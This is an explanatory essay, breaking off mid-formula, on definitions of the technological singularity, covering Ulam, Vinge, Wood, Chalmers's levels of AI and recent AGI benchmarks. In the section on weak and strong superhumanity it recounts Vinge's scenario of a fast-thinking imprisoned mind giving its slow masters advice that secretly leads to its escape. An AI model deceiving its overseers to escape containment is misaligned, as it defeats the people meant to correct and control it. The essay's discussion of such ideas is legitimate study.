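# Definitions of the technological singularity: general AI, recursive self-improvement and transcendence beyond human cognition

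## The word "singularity" and its use for technology

The technological singularity, usually called "the singularity", is a hypothetical turning point in history caused by technology. Most accounts tie it to artificial intelligence (AI), and above all to machines that equal or surpass the human mind, but writers disagree about what the word refers to. Some use it for the arrival of such a machine, and some for a runaway process in which machines design ever better machines. Others mean a period of very fast technological change, a limit on what humans can foresee, or a passage to a deeper form of consciousness.

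Nearly all of these accounts use the terms "general AI" and "superintelligence". General AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds humans across the full range of cognitive tasks, though authors differ on which humans and which tasks. Superintelligence is a much higher standard, which a machine that only matched humans would not meet. *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 1997 definition of it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. Bostrom left open what such an intellect would run on and whether it would have any experiences.

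The word "singularity" itself came to technology from mathematics and physics.

### Singularities in mathematics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no defined value or stops behaving well, for instance by growing without limit. The function 1/x has a singularity at x = 0 and behaves well everywhere else. It equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, and it has no value at zero.

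Writers on technology care about a particular version of this, a quantity that grows over time and would become infinite at a definite date. That is a finite-time singularity. Whether one occurs depends on how strongly growth feeds back on itself. Let x be the quantity in question (knowledge, say, or computing power), and suppose that its rate of growth depends only on how much of it there already is:

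dx/dt = a·x^k

Here dx/dt is the rate at which x grows, a is a positive constant that sets the overall speed, and the exponent k sets the strength of the feedback. Dividing both sides by x gives the relative growth rate, a·x^(k−1), which is the growth per unit of time as a fraction of x. How this rate changes as x grows depends on whether k is below, equal to or above 1.

With k below 1, the relative rate falls as x rises, so x keeps growing but each doubling takes longer than the one before. With k = 1, the relative rate is constant and every doubling takes the same time, so x grows exponentially but is finite at every date. With k above 1, the relative rate rises with x. Each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, and x passes every finite value before a calculable date.

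With a = 0.1, k = 2 and a starting value of x = 1, the equation is dx/dt = 0.1·x², and its solution is x = 10/(10 − t). At t = 10 the denominator reaches zero and x diverges. Going from 1 to 2 takes 5 units of time, from 2 to 4 takes 2.5, and from 4 to 8 takes 1.25. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the infinite series of doubling times adds up to 10. With the same a and starting value, the three kinds of growth compare as follows.

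| Time t | x with k = 0.5 | x with k = 1 | x with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 9.99 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | no value |

The three curves are still close together halfway to the divergence, so it would be hard to tell from noisy data for that period which curve fits. Past t = 10, the formula for k = 2 gives negative values, which are meaningless for a stock of knowledge.

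Growth can be faster than exponential without leading to a singularity, although for this equation the two go together. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives a simple counterexample in which x grows at the rate x·log(x). It eventually overtakes every exponential but remains finite at all times.

The best-known forecast of a finite-time singularity concerns human population. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to two millennia of world population estimates and found that it went to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the fit used twenty-four published estimates, running up to 1958, and the growth equation above with an exponent of about 2. Time reported that year that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population. The date has now passed, and the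 model had failed well before then. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, dates the departure from the curve to about 1970, although Willms reports that the population was still above the curve in 1994. *singularity as phase transition* (2011) attributes the departure mainly to falling fertility.

A growth model that ends in infinity can still be useful. Some economists have accepted only the exponential case, reasoning roughly that infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. Sandberg objects that a growth model need not hold for all time. An equation with k above 1 may describe several decades accurately, and its divergence then marks roughly where something outside the model has to take over. The modellers seem to agree. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* expresses doubt that anyone working in the field expects a real infinity. Sandberg also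 complains that the name has led people to assume that a technological singularity must be a mathematical one and to dismiss it as unphysical.

### Singularities and event horizons in physics

The physical meaning is similarly ambiguous. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, predicts that the centre of a black hole contains a point of infinite density, called the singularity. NASA's *Black Hole Anatomy* says that astronomers do not know whether this point is a physical structure or a purely mathematical one, and that the prediction may only show where relativity stops being adequate and quantum effects become important.

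Physicists do not agree on a definition of a singularity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) describes it as a breakdown of spacetime, which makes it awkward to call it a thing at a place, because there are no places without a well-behaved geometry. The most widely accepted criterion is that a spacetime is singular if some path through it stops short and cannot be extended. A traveller on that path would "run out of world" after a finite time.

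The event horizon is the boundary around the singularity inside which escape would require travelling faster than light, so nothing that happens within it can reach an observer outside. For a black hole as massive as the Sun, it lies about 3 km from the singularity, and it is not a solid surface, as StarDate's *Structure of a Black Hole* points out. A traveller could pass through it and go on falling. General relativity still works at the horizon but breaks down at the singularity. Writers on technology have borrowed both the idea of a boundary that blocks return and outside observation and the idea of a point where theory fails, often calling both "singularity".

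### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" entered discussion of technology through an obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who helped found game theory and the theory of computing. He died in February 1957, and his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote a long memoir of him for the American Mathematical Society. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it was making in human life. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

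That sentence is the only evidence, and it is weaker than its fame suggests. It is a paraphrase, and Ulam did not say which of the two men came up with the phrase. It follows von Neumann's remark that humanity might lose its present curiosity about science and turn to entirely different things. The conversation was about the pace of change and did not involve machine minds. The same memoir discusses von Neumann's unfinished work on automata and the nervous system, but Ulam did not connect that work to the singularity.

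Ulam may have meant "essential" in its mathematical sense, or he may just have meant "fundamental". In the mathematics of complex numbers, a function near an essential singularity comes as close as one likes to every possible value, instead of settling down or heading for infinity. Ulam and von Neumann both knew this. On the next page Ulam borrowed another term from the same branch of mathematics, writing that von Neumann foresaw events by "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function from a region where it is known into one where it is not, and Ulam may have had in mind that no such extension can reach a singularity.

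The modern use starts with Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. By his own recollection, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In January 1983 he published a short opinion piece in the magazine *Omni*, which he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He argued that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then pass through a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He took his examples from science fiction. He thought that realistic stories about an interstellar future had become impossible to write, and that an author who wanted to set a realistic story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between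 to keep the world intelligible.

Vinge gave the break a specific cause, minds smarter than human ones, whereas Ulam's sentence referred only to technology in general. The statistician I. J. Good had already argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at intellectual work could design still better machines, but he didn't use the word "singularity". Vinge also took the metaphor from black holes rather than mathematics. He referred to the centre of a black hole, though the horizon around the centre makes it impenetrable to an outside observer.

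In *Technological Singularity*, the essay that spread the idea widely, Vinge (1993) observed that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity. He repeated the distinction in a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, saying that both men expected an unknowable future but that von Neumann's notion was "not quite the same thing".

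Readers soon confused Ulam's meaning with Vinge's. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes a 1989 passage from Stiegler's story *The Gentle Seduction* that credits the singularity to Vinge but defines it as Ulam did, as a time when technology changes too fast for people to keep up. The event horizon has also been used as a metaphor. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, quotes Elon Musk, who in February 2025 placed humanity "on the event horizon of the singularity", and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who four months later placed it past the horizon. Klainerman, a mathematician who has worked on the stability of black holes, takes the horizon to stand for a point of no return, the achievement of a system that can improve itself without human help. On that reading, humanity would cross the horizon before it reached the singularity.

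### Five definitions and what separates them

In 2009 Sandberg listed nine meanings of "singularity", from accelerating change to literally infinite progress, and noted that some critics wanted to drop the word. Many of these meanings overlap, and writers often combine them. Vinge's 1993 essay uses several. Five definitions cover most current uses.

- The singularity is the arrival of general AI or, in stricter versions, of superintelligence.
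- The singularity is a prediction horizon, the point beyond which humans could no longer foresee events because smarter minds would shape them.
- The singularity is an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and the improved AI is better at making the next improvement.
- The singularity is a period in which technological progress, feeding on itself, becomes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly.
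- The singularity is a transition to a deeper form of consciousness, which humans might reach by joining their minds with machine intelligence.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the main source for the definition based on accelerating change and an important source for the one based on consciousness. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes the usual expectation as "a kind of Transcendence stripped of mysticism", which is close to the consciousness definition, though that definition sounds the most remote from engineering.

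These definitions differ on what sort of thing a singularity is. Sandberg noted the confusion over whether the word refers to a single point, the process that leads there or a long historical trend. The arrival of general AI is an event, so in principle it has a date, even if people argue about it afterwards. An intelligence explosion is a process, which can begin and then stall. Accelerating change spans a period, which can be well under way before people agree that it has started. Each definition therefore requires different evidence to show that the singularity has happened.

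The definitions also refer to different stages of a causal chain. The arrival of a certain kind of mind is the cause, recursive self-improvement is a mechanism, and the loss of foresight is a consequence. This difference often goes unnoticed because people who use the word tend to expect the whole chain. But suppose engineers build a general AI and its attempts to improve itself soon run into diminishing returns. Two people could agree on every fact about the machine and still disagree about whether the singularity had happened, if one defines it by the arrival of general AI and the other requires an intelligence explosion.

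These accounts also differ on who or what changes. Good wrote about a machine, while Ulam's sentence is about the human race. Vinge allowed for both, since his routes to superhuman intelligence included close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. The difference matters most when the singularity is defined by consciousness. Bostrom's superintelligence need not have any subjective experience, so a machine without any could outthink every human being, set off an intelligence explosion and put the future beyond human prediction, but that alone would not make it a deeper form of consciousness.

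## The arrival of general AI

Many people use "the singularity" to mean the creation of general AI. The futurist David Wood gives one of the fuller versions of this view in his book *The Singularity Principles*. His chapter on definitions, which is online as Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, begins by equating the singularity with the anticipated creation of AGI. He then defines it more carefully, in four clauses:

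1. It is a radical break in human history, without precedent.
2. The emergence of AIs that are comprehensively more intelligent than humans sets it off.
3. Once the change starts, it takes a fairly short time, perhaps a decade at most.
4. Its outcomes are practically impossible to foresee.

### Wood's four clauses

Clause 1 echoes Ulam's report of his conversation with von Neumann, which Wood quotes. The clause rules out the much weaker sense used at Singularity University, where "singularity" means roughly the disruption that follows when a fast-improving technology overtakes an older one, as digital photography overtook film. Wood thinks such disruptions are worth studying, but he wants to reserve the word for a break in human history as a whole.

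Clause 2 expresses this view. Wood's reason for it is that humans will no longer be the most intelligent species on the planet. This requires AI to surpass humans, whereas the general AI in the chapter's opening sentence need only match them. Wood does not comment on the difference, apparently because he expects a system that matches humans to go on to surpass them. He also allows that this could happen without anyone planning it. Engineers could recombine existing hardware and software and find that the whole network was far more intelligent than its parts, before anyone had worked out how general intelligence arises in the brain.

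Wood deliberately leaves self-awareness out of the definition. He objects to the claim that the singularity will come when an AI "becomes self-aware" because the phrase confuses the ability to examine and redesign one's own code with having conscious thoughts and feelings. Without feeling anything, a system that can redesign itself might improve faster than anyone expected.

Clause 3 concerns what happens after the machine exists. If AIs surpassed humans in all areas but human life then took forty years to change, clause 2 would be true and clause 3 false, so by Wood's definition there would have been no singularity. Because he expects the change to be fast, Wood concludes that people have to act before superintelligent AI emerges, since humans will probably not be able to control what happens afterward.

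Clause 4 is close to Vinge's idea. To show why something with an unforeseeable outcome can still call for urgent action, Wood imagines a terrorist who has wired a nuclear bomb to an unpredictable radioactive decay. Everybody knows the explosion will be devastating, but not when it will happen. The analogy is loose, since clause 4 is about effects rather than timing. Wood also quotes an 1873 essay by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, which fits better. Maxwell wrote of "singular points" at which an influence too small to notice determines something large, such as which of two valleys a traveller on a watershed goes down into.

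Clause 2 describes a machine, and the other clauses describe its effects on the world, which observers could confirm only later. In the simplest form of the view, clause 2 is the definition and the rest are forecasts.

### The case for a threshold

The best reason to define the singularity by a level of ability is that people can test for one by giving a machine a set of tasks, and they can know the result the same week. A runaway process is much harder to recognise while it is happening, since its early growth can look ordinary. A shift to a deeper form of consciousness might show no outward sign, or make sense only to those who had already gone through it. Wood wants developers to watch for "canary signals" that a system is about to reach general AI, which requires a condition they can check in advance. He admits that experts disagree about which signals are meaningful.

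There is also a case for putting the threshold at the human level. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, argues that an AI with a narrower range than a person remains a tool that makes people more productive. An AI that can do almost everything a person can do is more like an addition to the labour force, or even a new species, and could change the rate of economic growth. Ben Goertzel, who helped to establish the term AGI, calls the human level "an arbitrary point" in an interview with Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Both may be right. The human level has no special place among all possible minds, but the world's jobs and institutions are designed for workers of roughly that level.

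### Chalmers's three levels

"Human level" is vague, however, and the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, split it up. He used three terms:

- AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is artificial intelligence more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

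Chalmers used the gap between a mouse and the most intelligent human as a rough gauge of how far superintelligence would exceed that human. He assumed for the sake of argument that a single measure of intelligence applies to every system, which many researchers doubt. He judged intelligence by behaviour alone, so his levels leave open whether a system is conscious. He did not count speed, so a machine that thought exactly like an average person but a million times faster would be AI and not AI+.

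AI and AI+ are as far apart as an ordinary person and the cleverest person alive. Wood's opening sentence puts the singularity at about the level of AI, but his clause 2 puts it nearer AI+. Forecasts also differ in which level they predict. According to Chalmers, Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that human-level intelligence (AI) would exist by 2030, while Vinge predicted in 1993 that greater-than-human intelligence (AI+) would appear between 2005 and 2030. Chalmers reserves the word "singularity" for an intelligence explosion and does not define it by any of the three levels.

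### Which humans and which tasks

Definitions of AGI have differed since the term appeared. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain and could serve in essentially any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 for a book that Goertzel was editing. The book's definition, which made no comparison with people, stressed autonomy, self-understanding and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was built.

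OpenAI's Charter sets an economic standard for AGI, defining it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". As Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out, this requires both a broad range of work and the autonomy to do it without a person directing every step. The Charter does not specify which humans the systems must outperform, and "most" could refer to occupations, hours worked or wages paid. Todd takes the definition to mean that employers would rather hire the AI for almost any job. Sam Altman's *Our principles* (April 2026) still gave AGI as the company's mission but did not define it.

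*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, sets out the best-known graded scheme. It rates systems on generality (narrow or general) and on performance compared with people. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled human. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper classed the Go-playing program AlphaGo as a narrow Virtuoso. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) placed general systems of about 2024 no higher than Emerging on this scale.

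"Competent" is a harder standard than Chalmers's AI because it compares systems with skilled adults, and the average person is not a skilled translator or accountant. "Superhuman" is about where AI+ begins, and nothing on the DeepMind scale corresponds to AI++. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that physical abilities increase a system's generality on the DeepMind scale but are not required for it. It also reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that generality, too, comes in degrees. They proposed five levels of it.

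*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists drew up over a century by studying how people's scores on different tests correlate. Ten broad abilities from the theory each count for 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI. The paper divides each ability into narrower tasks adapted from tests for people. Long-term memory storage, for instance, includes retelling the gist of a story and recalling a short sequence exactly after a delay. The paper specifies tasks rather than fixed questions so that anyone can mark a system by hand using the best tests available at the time.

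They scored two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
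| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled in two years, but Hendrycks and colleagues put more weight on the "jagged" profile of scores. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics but zero in long-term memory storage. They argue that developers hide such gaps with workarounds, such as including a very long text in a model's input so that it seems to remember. They also warn that the total can mislead, because a system that scored 90% overall but zero in memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend reporting all ten scores.

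*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) extends this approach by including balance between the abilities in the measure. The ordinary mean of GPT-5's ten scores is 57%, but their geometric mean, the tenth root of their product, is zero because one score is zero.

The project's website lists AGI Scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, not for the much stronger models of 2026. Todd guessed in early 2026 that GPT-5.4 would score higher, especially on memory, but would not reach 100%. He also doubted that 100% would be enough for general AI, because some abilities are hard to write tests for.

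*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) identifies a different gap in the psychometric definition, which omits autonomous action and leaves open whether answering a tester's prompts well is enough. A system could therefore score 100% and still not meet OpenAI's definition because it needed a person to direct it.

In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proposed replacing the single score with a profile across ten faculties. These overlap with the faculties of Hendrycks and colleagues but add, among others, attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). Testers would give the same unpublished tasks, under the same conditions, to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then work out what percentage of the sample the system beats on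 each faculty. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half of the sample, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anybody in it. The profiles are so far hypothetical, and Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

| Definition | Which humans | Which tasks | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
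| Chalmers, AI | An average human | Whatever the intelligence measure covers | At least equal |
| OpenAI, Charter | Unspecified | Most economically valuable work | Outperform, with high autonomy |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI | Skilled adults | A wide range of non-physical tasks | 50th percentile or above |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Ten cognitive abilities | 100% |
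| Burnell and colleagues | Adults with at least upper secondary education | Ten cognitive faculties | A percentile for each, with no single pass mark |

If the singularity is the arrival of general AI, each row of this table could give it a different date. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whose threshold is among the lowest, told Musser that AGI came with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could attempt an open-ended range of tasks. That is a defensible use of "general", but it would put the singularity several years in the past, at a moment that caused no break in human history, and would make Wood's clause 1 false. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that benchmark and economic definitions weaken a term that used to require flexible competence in unfamiliar situations.

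### Testing for the threshold

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* reported in September 2026 that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted, although the main advantage of the threshold view was that people could test for the threshold. The most famous candidate is the imitation game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in typed conversation. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, researchers thought for decades that the game was nearly impossible to pass and that passing it would be a strong sign of AGI. In a 2025 experiment, people who had talked for five minutes with both a human and GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73% of the time. Leading language models of that period still made mistakes that few people would, such as miscounting the letter r in "strawberry".

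More recent tests focus on learning. ARC-AGI-3, from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, places a system in an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the test counts the actions a system takes because a score for completion alone would not show how efficiently it had learned.

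OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on this test with the standard software and 99.9% with a special adapter. According to Business Standard, the standard software discards a model's reasoning after every move so that testers can compare models from different companies fairly, whereas the adapter let Astra keep its reasoning. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* adds that rival developers had no access to the adapter. If the pass mark were 90%, the same model would have passed with the adapter and failed without it. A human player remembers the previous move, so the adapter arguably makes the comparison with people fairer, but it makes the comparison between companies less fair.

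Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They admit that this is like concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent.

ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was AGI. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, Walsh calls the test a measure of one part of AGI, the ability to adapt efficiently to new problems, and suggests that the "general" in the name probably rules out any single test. One alternative is to agree beforehand on a list of varied tasks. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage agreed on ten, and AGI Society reports that they would take success at eight or more as strong evidence of generality. Such a list makes the arrival of general AI checkable enough for the threshold view, but only for people who accept the list.

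### General AI as a milestone

Even a perfect test for general AI would not answer the main objection to this definition, which is that general AI might exist for decades without changing much else. A company might build a system that equals an average adult at every cognitive task but costs more per hour than an adult's wage. The system would qualify as AI in Chalmers's sense, but most employers would have no use for it. It would not speed up AI research much either, since the average adult is not an AI researcher. On this view, general AI is a milestone on the way to the singularity. Kurzweil treats it this way, dating human-level AI to 2029 and the singularity to 2045.

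Hendrycks and colleagues similarly distinguish AGI from superintelligence, from "Recursive AI", which could carry out all of AI research without human input, and from "Replacement AI", which would do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. An AI could meet their definition of AGI without being any of these.

They add that some strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before AGI. Todd likewise thinks AI could automate AI research before it can do most other jobs. In that case, the great changes might begin before any AI had passed a test for general AI, so the arrival of AGI would not mark their start.

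Part of the objection assumes that general AI would be like one more ordinary person. But a developer can run many copies of a program, and its abilities would probably be more uneven than a person's. If AI systems stay as uneven as GPT-5 was, the first one to reach the human median in its weakest ability will already be far above the median in its strongest. Such a system might do a good deal of research as soon as it qualified as general AI. However, running costs could limit the number of copies, and its strengths might not be the ones that research needs.

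### The extension premise

Chalmers gives a more general reason to think that the milestone would not stay isolated. He calls it the extension premise: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters. Defeaters are anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. His argument turns on the idea of an extendible method, which is a method of producing intelligence that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. It runs as follows:

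1. If there is AI, an extendible method will produce it.
2. If an extendible method produces AI, we will soon afterwards have the capacity to extend the method.
3. Extending the method will yield AI+.
4. So, absent defeaters, if there is AI, there will soon afterwards be AI+.

Chalmers takes steps 2 and 3 to follow from the definition of an extendible method, so his argument depends almost entirely on step 1. He supports that step by considering how people might build an AI. Programmers can improve almost any program they write. If a learning algorithm produced the AI, they could improve the algorithm or train it for longer. If artificial evolution produced it, they could improve the evolutionary process and let it continue.

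He allows two exceptions, biological reproduction and brain emulation. Reproduction already creates human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not make the children geniuses, at least without something like genetic engineering. Brain emulation means simulating a brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Beyond a certain point, improving the simulation only makes it a more faithful copy of the same mind.

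Emulation could still help indirectly. Researchers might run emulated brains on faster hardware or in large groups, modify them, or use them to learn how thinking works. Chalmers therefore needs only a weaker form of step 1, in which a non-extendible method would soon lead to an extendible one.

An opponent can reply that humans are at a limit. Perhaps no system can be more intelligent than we are, there is no easy path from minds like ours to more intelligent ones, or we can create intelligence only up to the human level. Chalmers finds none of these possibilities very plausible in advance, since it would be a coincidence for the limit to be exactly where we are.

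The evidence since 2010 mostly supports him. The strongest AI systems come from machine learning, one of the methods he considered extendible, and developers have kept improving it. The AGI Score's rise from 27% to 57% reflects that improvement, but the score cannot show whether the method goes past human ability, because the scale stops at 100%. Results in single fields are better evidence of that. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3. AGI Society also reports that OpenAI has proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proposed proof, and the company then used Astra to formalise and verify it. Both results suggest that the method can go past the human level. However, AI+ requires more than exceptional ability in some fields,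 and a system that was brilliant at mathematics but poor at learning from experience would not clearly qualify.

Chalmers also uses "soon after" loosely, stipulating that it means within decades, although he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable. The sixteen years between Kurzweil's two dates fall within that limit, so someone can accept the extension premise and still hold that general AI comes well before the singularity. The premise is more useful to Wood, because it links the general AI of his opening sentence to the superior machines of clause 2. However, it takes the argument only as far as AI+. To get from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers relies on Good's argument about machines that design better machines.

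## A limit on what humans can predict

Chalmers's levels measure what a machine can do, while Vinge's definition also involves what people can no longer do once such a machine exists. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described the singularity as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He did not list the models, but they presumably include the assumption, behind nearly all forecasting, that humans will remain the most intelligent beings.

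### Vinge's 1993 definition

Vinge saw four routes to minds greater than human:

- Computers might "wake up" with superhuman intelligence.
- A large computer network, together with its users, might wake up as one superhuman entity.
- The links between people and computers might become so close that the users would count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

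The first three depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his window of 2005 to 2030 mainly on its steady improvement over decades. He gave dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising success within thirty years for the past thirty years. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) kept the dates but no longer listed biology as a separate route, and he added "Digital Gaia", a mass of tiny networked sensors and processors spread through people and everything they make.

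Vinge argued from evolution that smarter minds would make the old models useless, not just out of date. Animals mostly adapt at the pace of natural selection, but people can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can simulate outcomes in their heads instead of trying everything out in the world. He thought machines that ran such simulations much faster still would make the future as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. This argument is mostly about speed, which fits awkwardly with his later claim that speed alone gives only the lesser kind of superhuman mind.

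Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity, so fast progress without it would not count. He expected such progress to produce "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", and referred to Gunther Stent, who in 1969 predicted a golden age in which progress ends. In Vinge's version, engineers fail to automate the design of increasingly complex hardware, so it stops improving, and the powerful machines they already have never become conscious. A later talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, again compared an optimistic future without superhuman minds to Stent's golden age.

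Vinge therefore excluded this future by definition and also predicted that its progress would stall. One can accept the definition but doubt the prediction. Suppose human researchers with good but mindless tools cured most diseases by 2040, made energy almost free and showed no sign of slowing down. Vinge would have been wrong about the stall, but there would still have been no singularity in his sense.

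### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind while arguing that nobody could keep one locked up. He asked readers to imagine being imprisoned in their homes by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoners. One day for the masters would feel like about 2,700 years to a prisoner, enough time to devise helpful advice that would also lead to an escape. Vinge called a mind like this prisoner's, humanlike but much faster, "weakly superhuman".

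Strong superhumanity would require a different kind of mind. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight, even after a thousand years of experience, though he thought rewiring the mind first might change the result. In Chalmers's terms, a weakly superhuman mind would not be AI+.

Only a strongly superhuman mind would transcend human cognition. A weakly superhuman mind is just faster, so a person could think anything it thinks, given enough time. If it stopped and wrote out its reasoning, people could in principle catch up. In 1998 Vinge applied this distinction to uploading, which means moving a person's mind to a computer by reproducing how the brain works. Uploads that only ran faster would seem superhuman to the outside world, but their minds would not become much greater.

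The future could become unpredictable without strong superhumanity. If a million uploaded engineers each did a century's work every hour, nobody outside could foresee next week's technology, although people might understand all of it once somebody explained it. Strong superhumanity is needed only to claim that people could not understand the new world even while looking at it. Vinge's phrase about discarded models covers both situations.

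Vinge admitted that it is hard to say what strong superhumanity would be like. Near the end of the essay, he suggested that such beings would communicate at widely varying rates, some much faster than speech or writing. They might copy and merge parts of themselves, and a self might grow or shrink to suit the problem it was working on. Such minds would be strange, but Vinge described them in a few sentences that most readers can follow, so his description does not show that they would be beyond human understanding.

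The dog example has a similar weakness. People can follow an abstract explanation, unlike dogs, so the step from dog to human may not be a good guide to the step from human to superhuman. The economist Robin Hanson argued that a creature with a human level of cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge replied in 1998 that he had no "killer argument" against this. He had even come to find it plausible that the conscious part of a superhuman would be no deeper than a person's, but would draw on extraordinarily good intuition.

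### Whether foresight requires equal intelligence

Vinge's claim about how little humans can predict varied in strength. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, recorded by Elon University, he said that things would be "completely unknowable" beyond the singularity. In 1998 Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the concept. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them, as Hanson reports in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Vinge's audiences had usually doubted that machines could match people at all, but this group most often objected to his claim of unknowability. He said that his intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he was only prepared to call a milder one "very credible", namely that superhuman intelligence would produce forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past.

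Hanson found it hard to object to that wording. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) preserve fifteen posts from the open email debate that followed. In one, Hanson complained that Vinge now seemed to mean only that superhumans would bring big changes. That is a little unfair, since "less understandable" means more than "big", but the mild claim is much less striking than the strong one.

One argument for the strong claim is that a forecaster would have to be at least as smart as a superhuman intelligence to know what it would do. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky summarised this argument in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that sorted views of the singularity into three schools. The usual example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Someone who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position could play as well as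 Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue cannot predict all of its moves.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* concludes that programmers who write a superhuman chess program have to give up the ability to predict its exact moves unaided. They can still predict that it will win, and the stronger they believe it to be, the more confident they can be of that.

Chess ratings put numbers on this. In the Elo system, the difference d between two players' ratings determines the stronger player's expected score per game, E, with a draw counting as half a point. The modern formula is:

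E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

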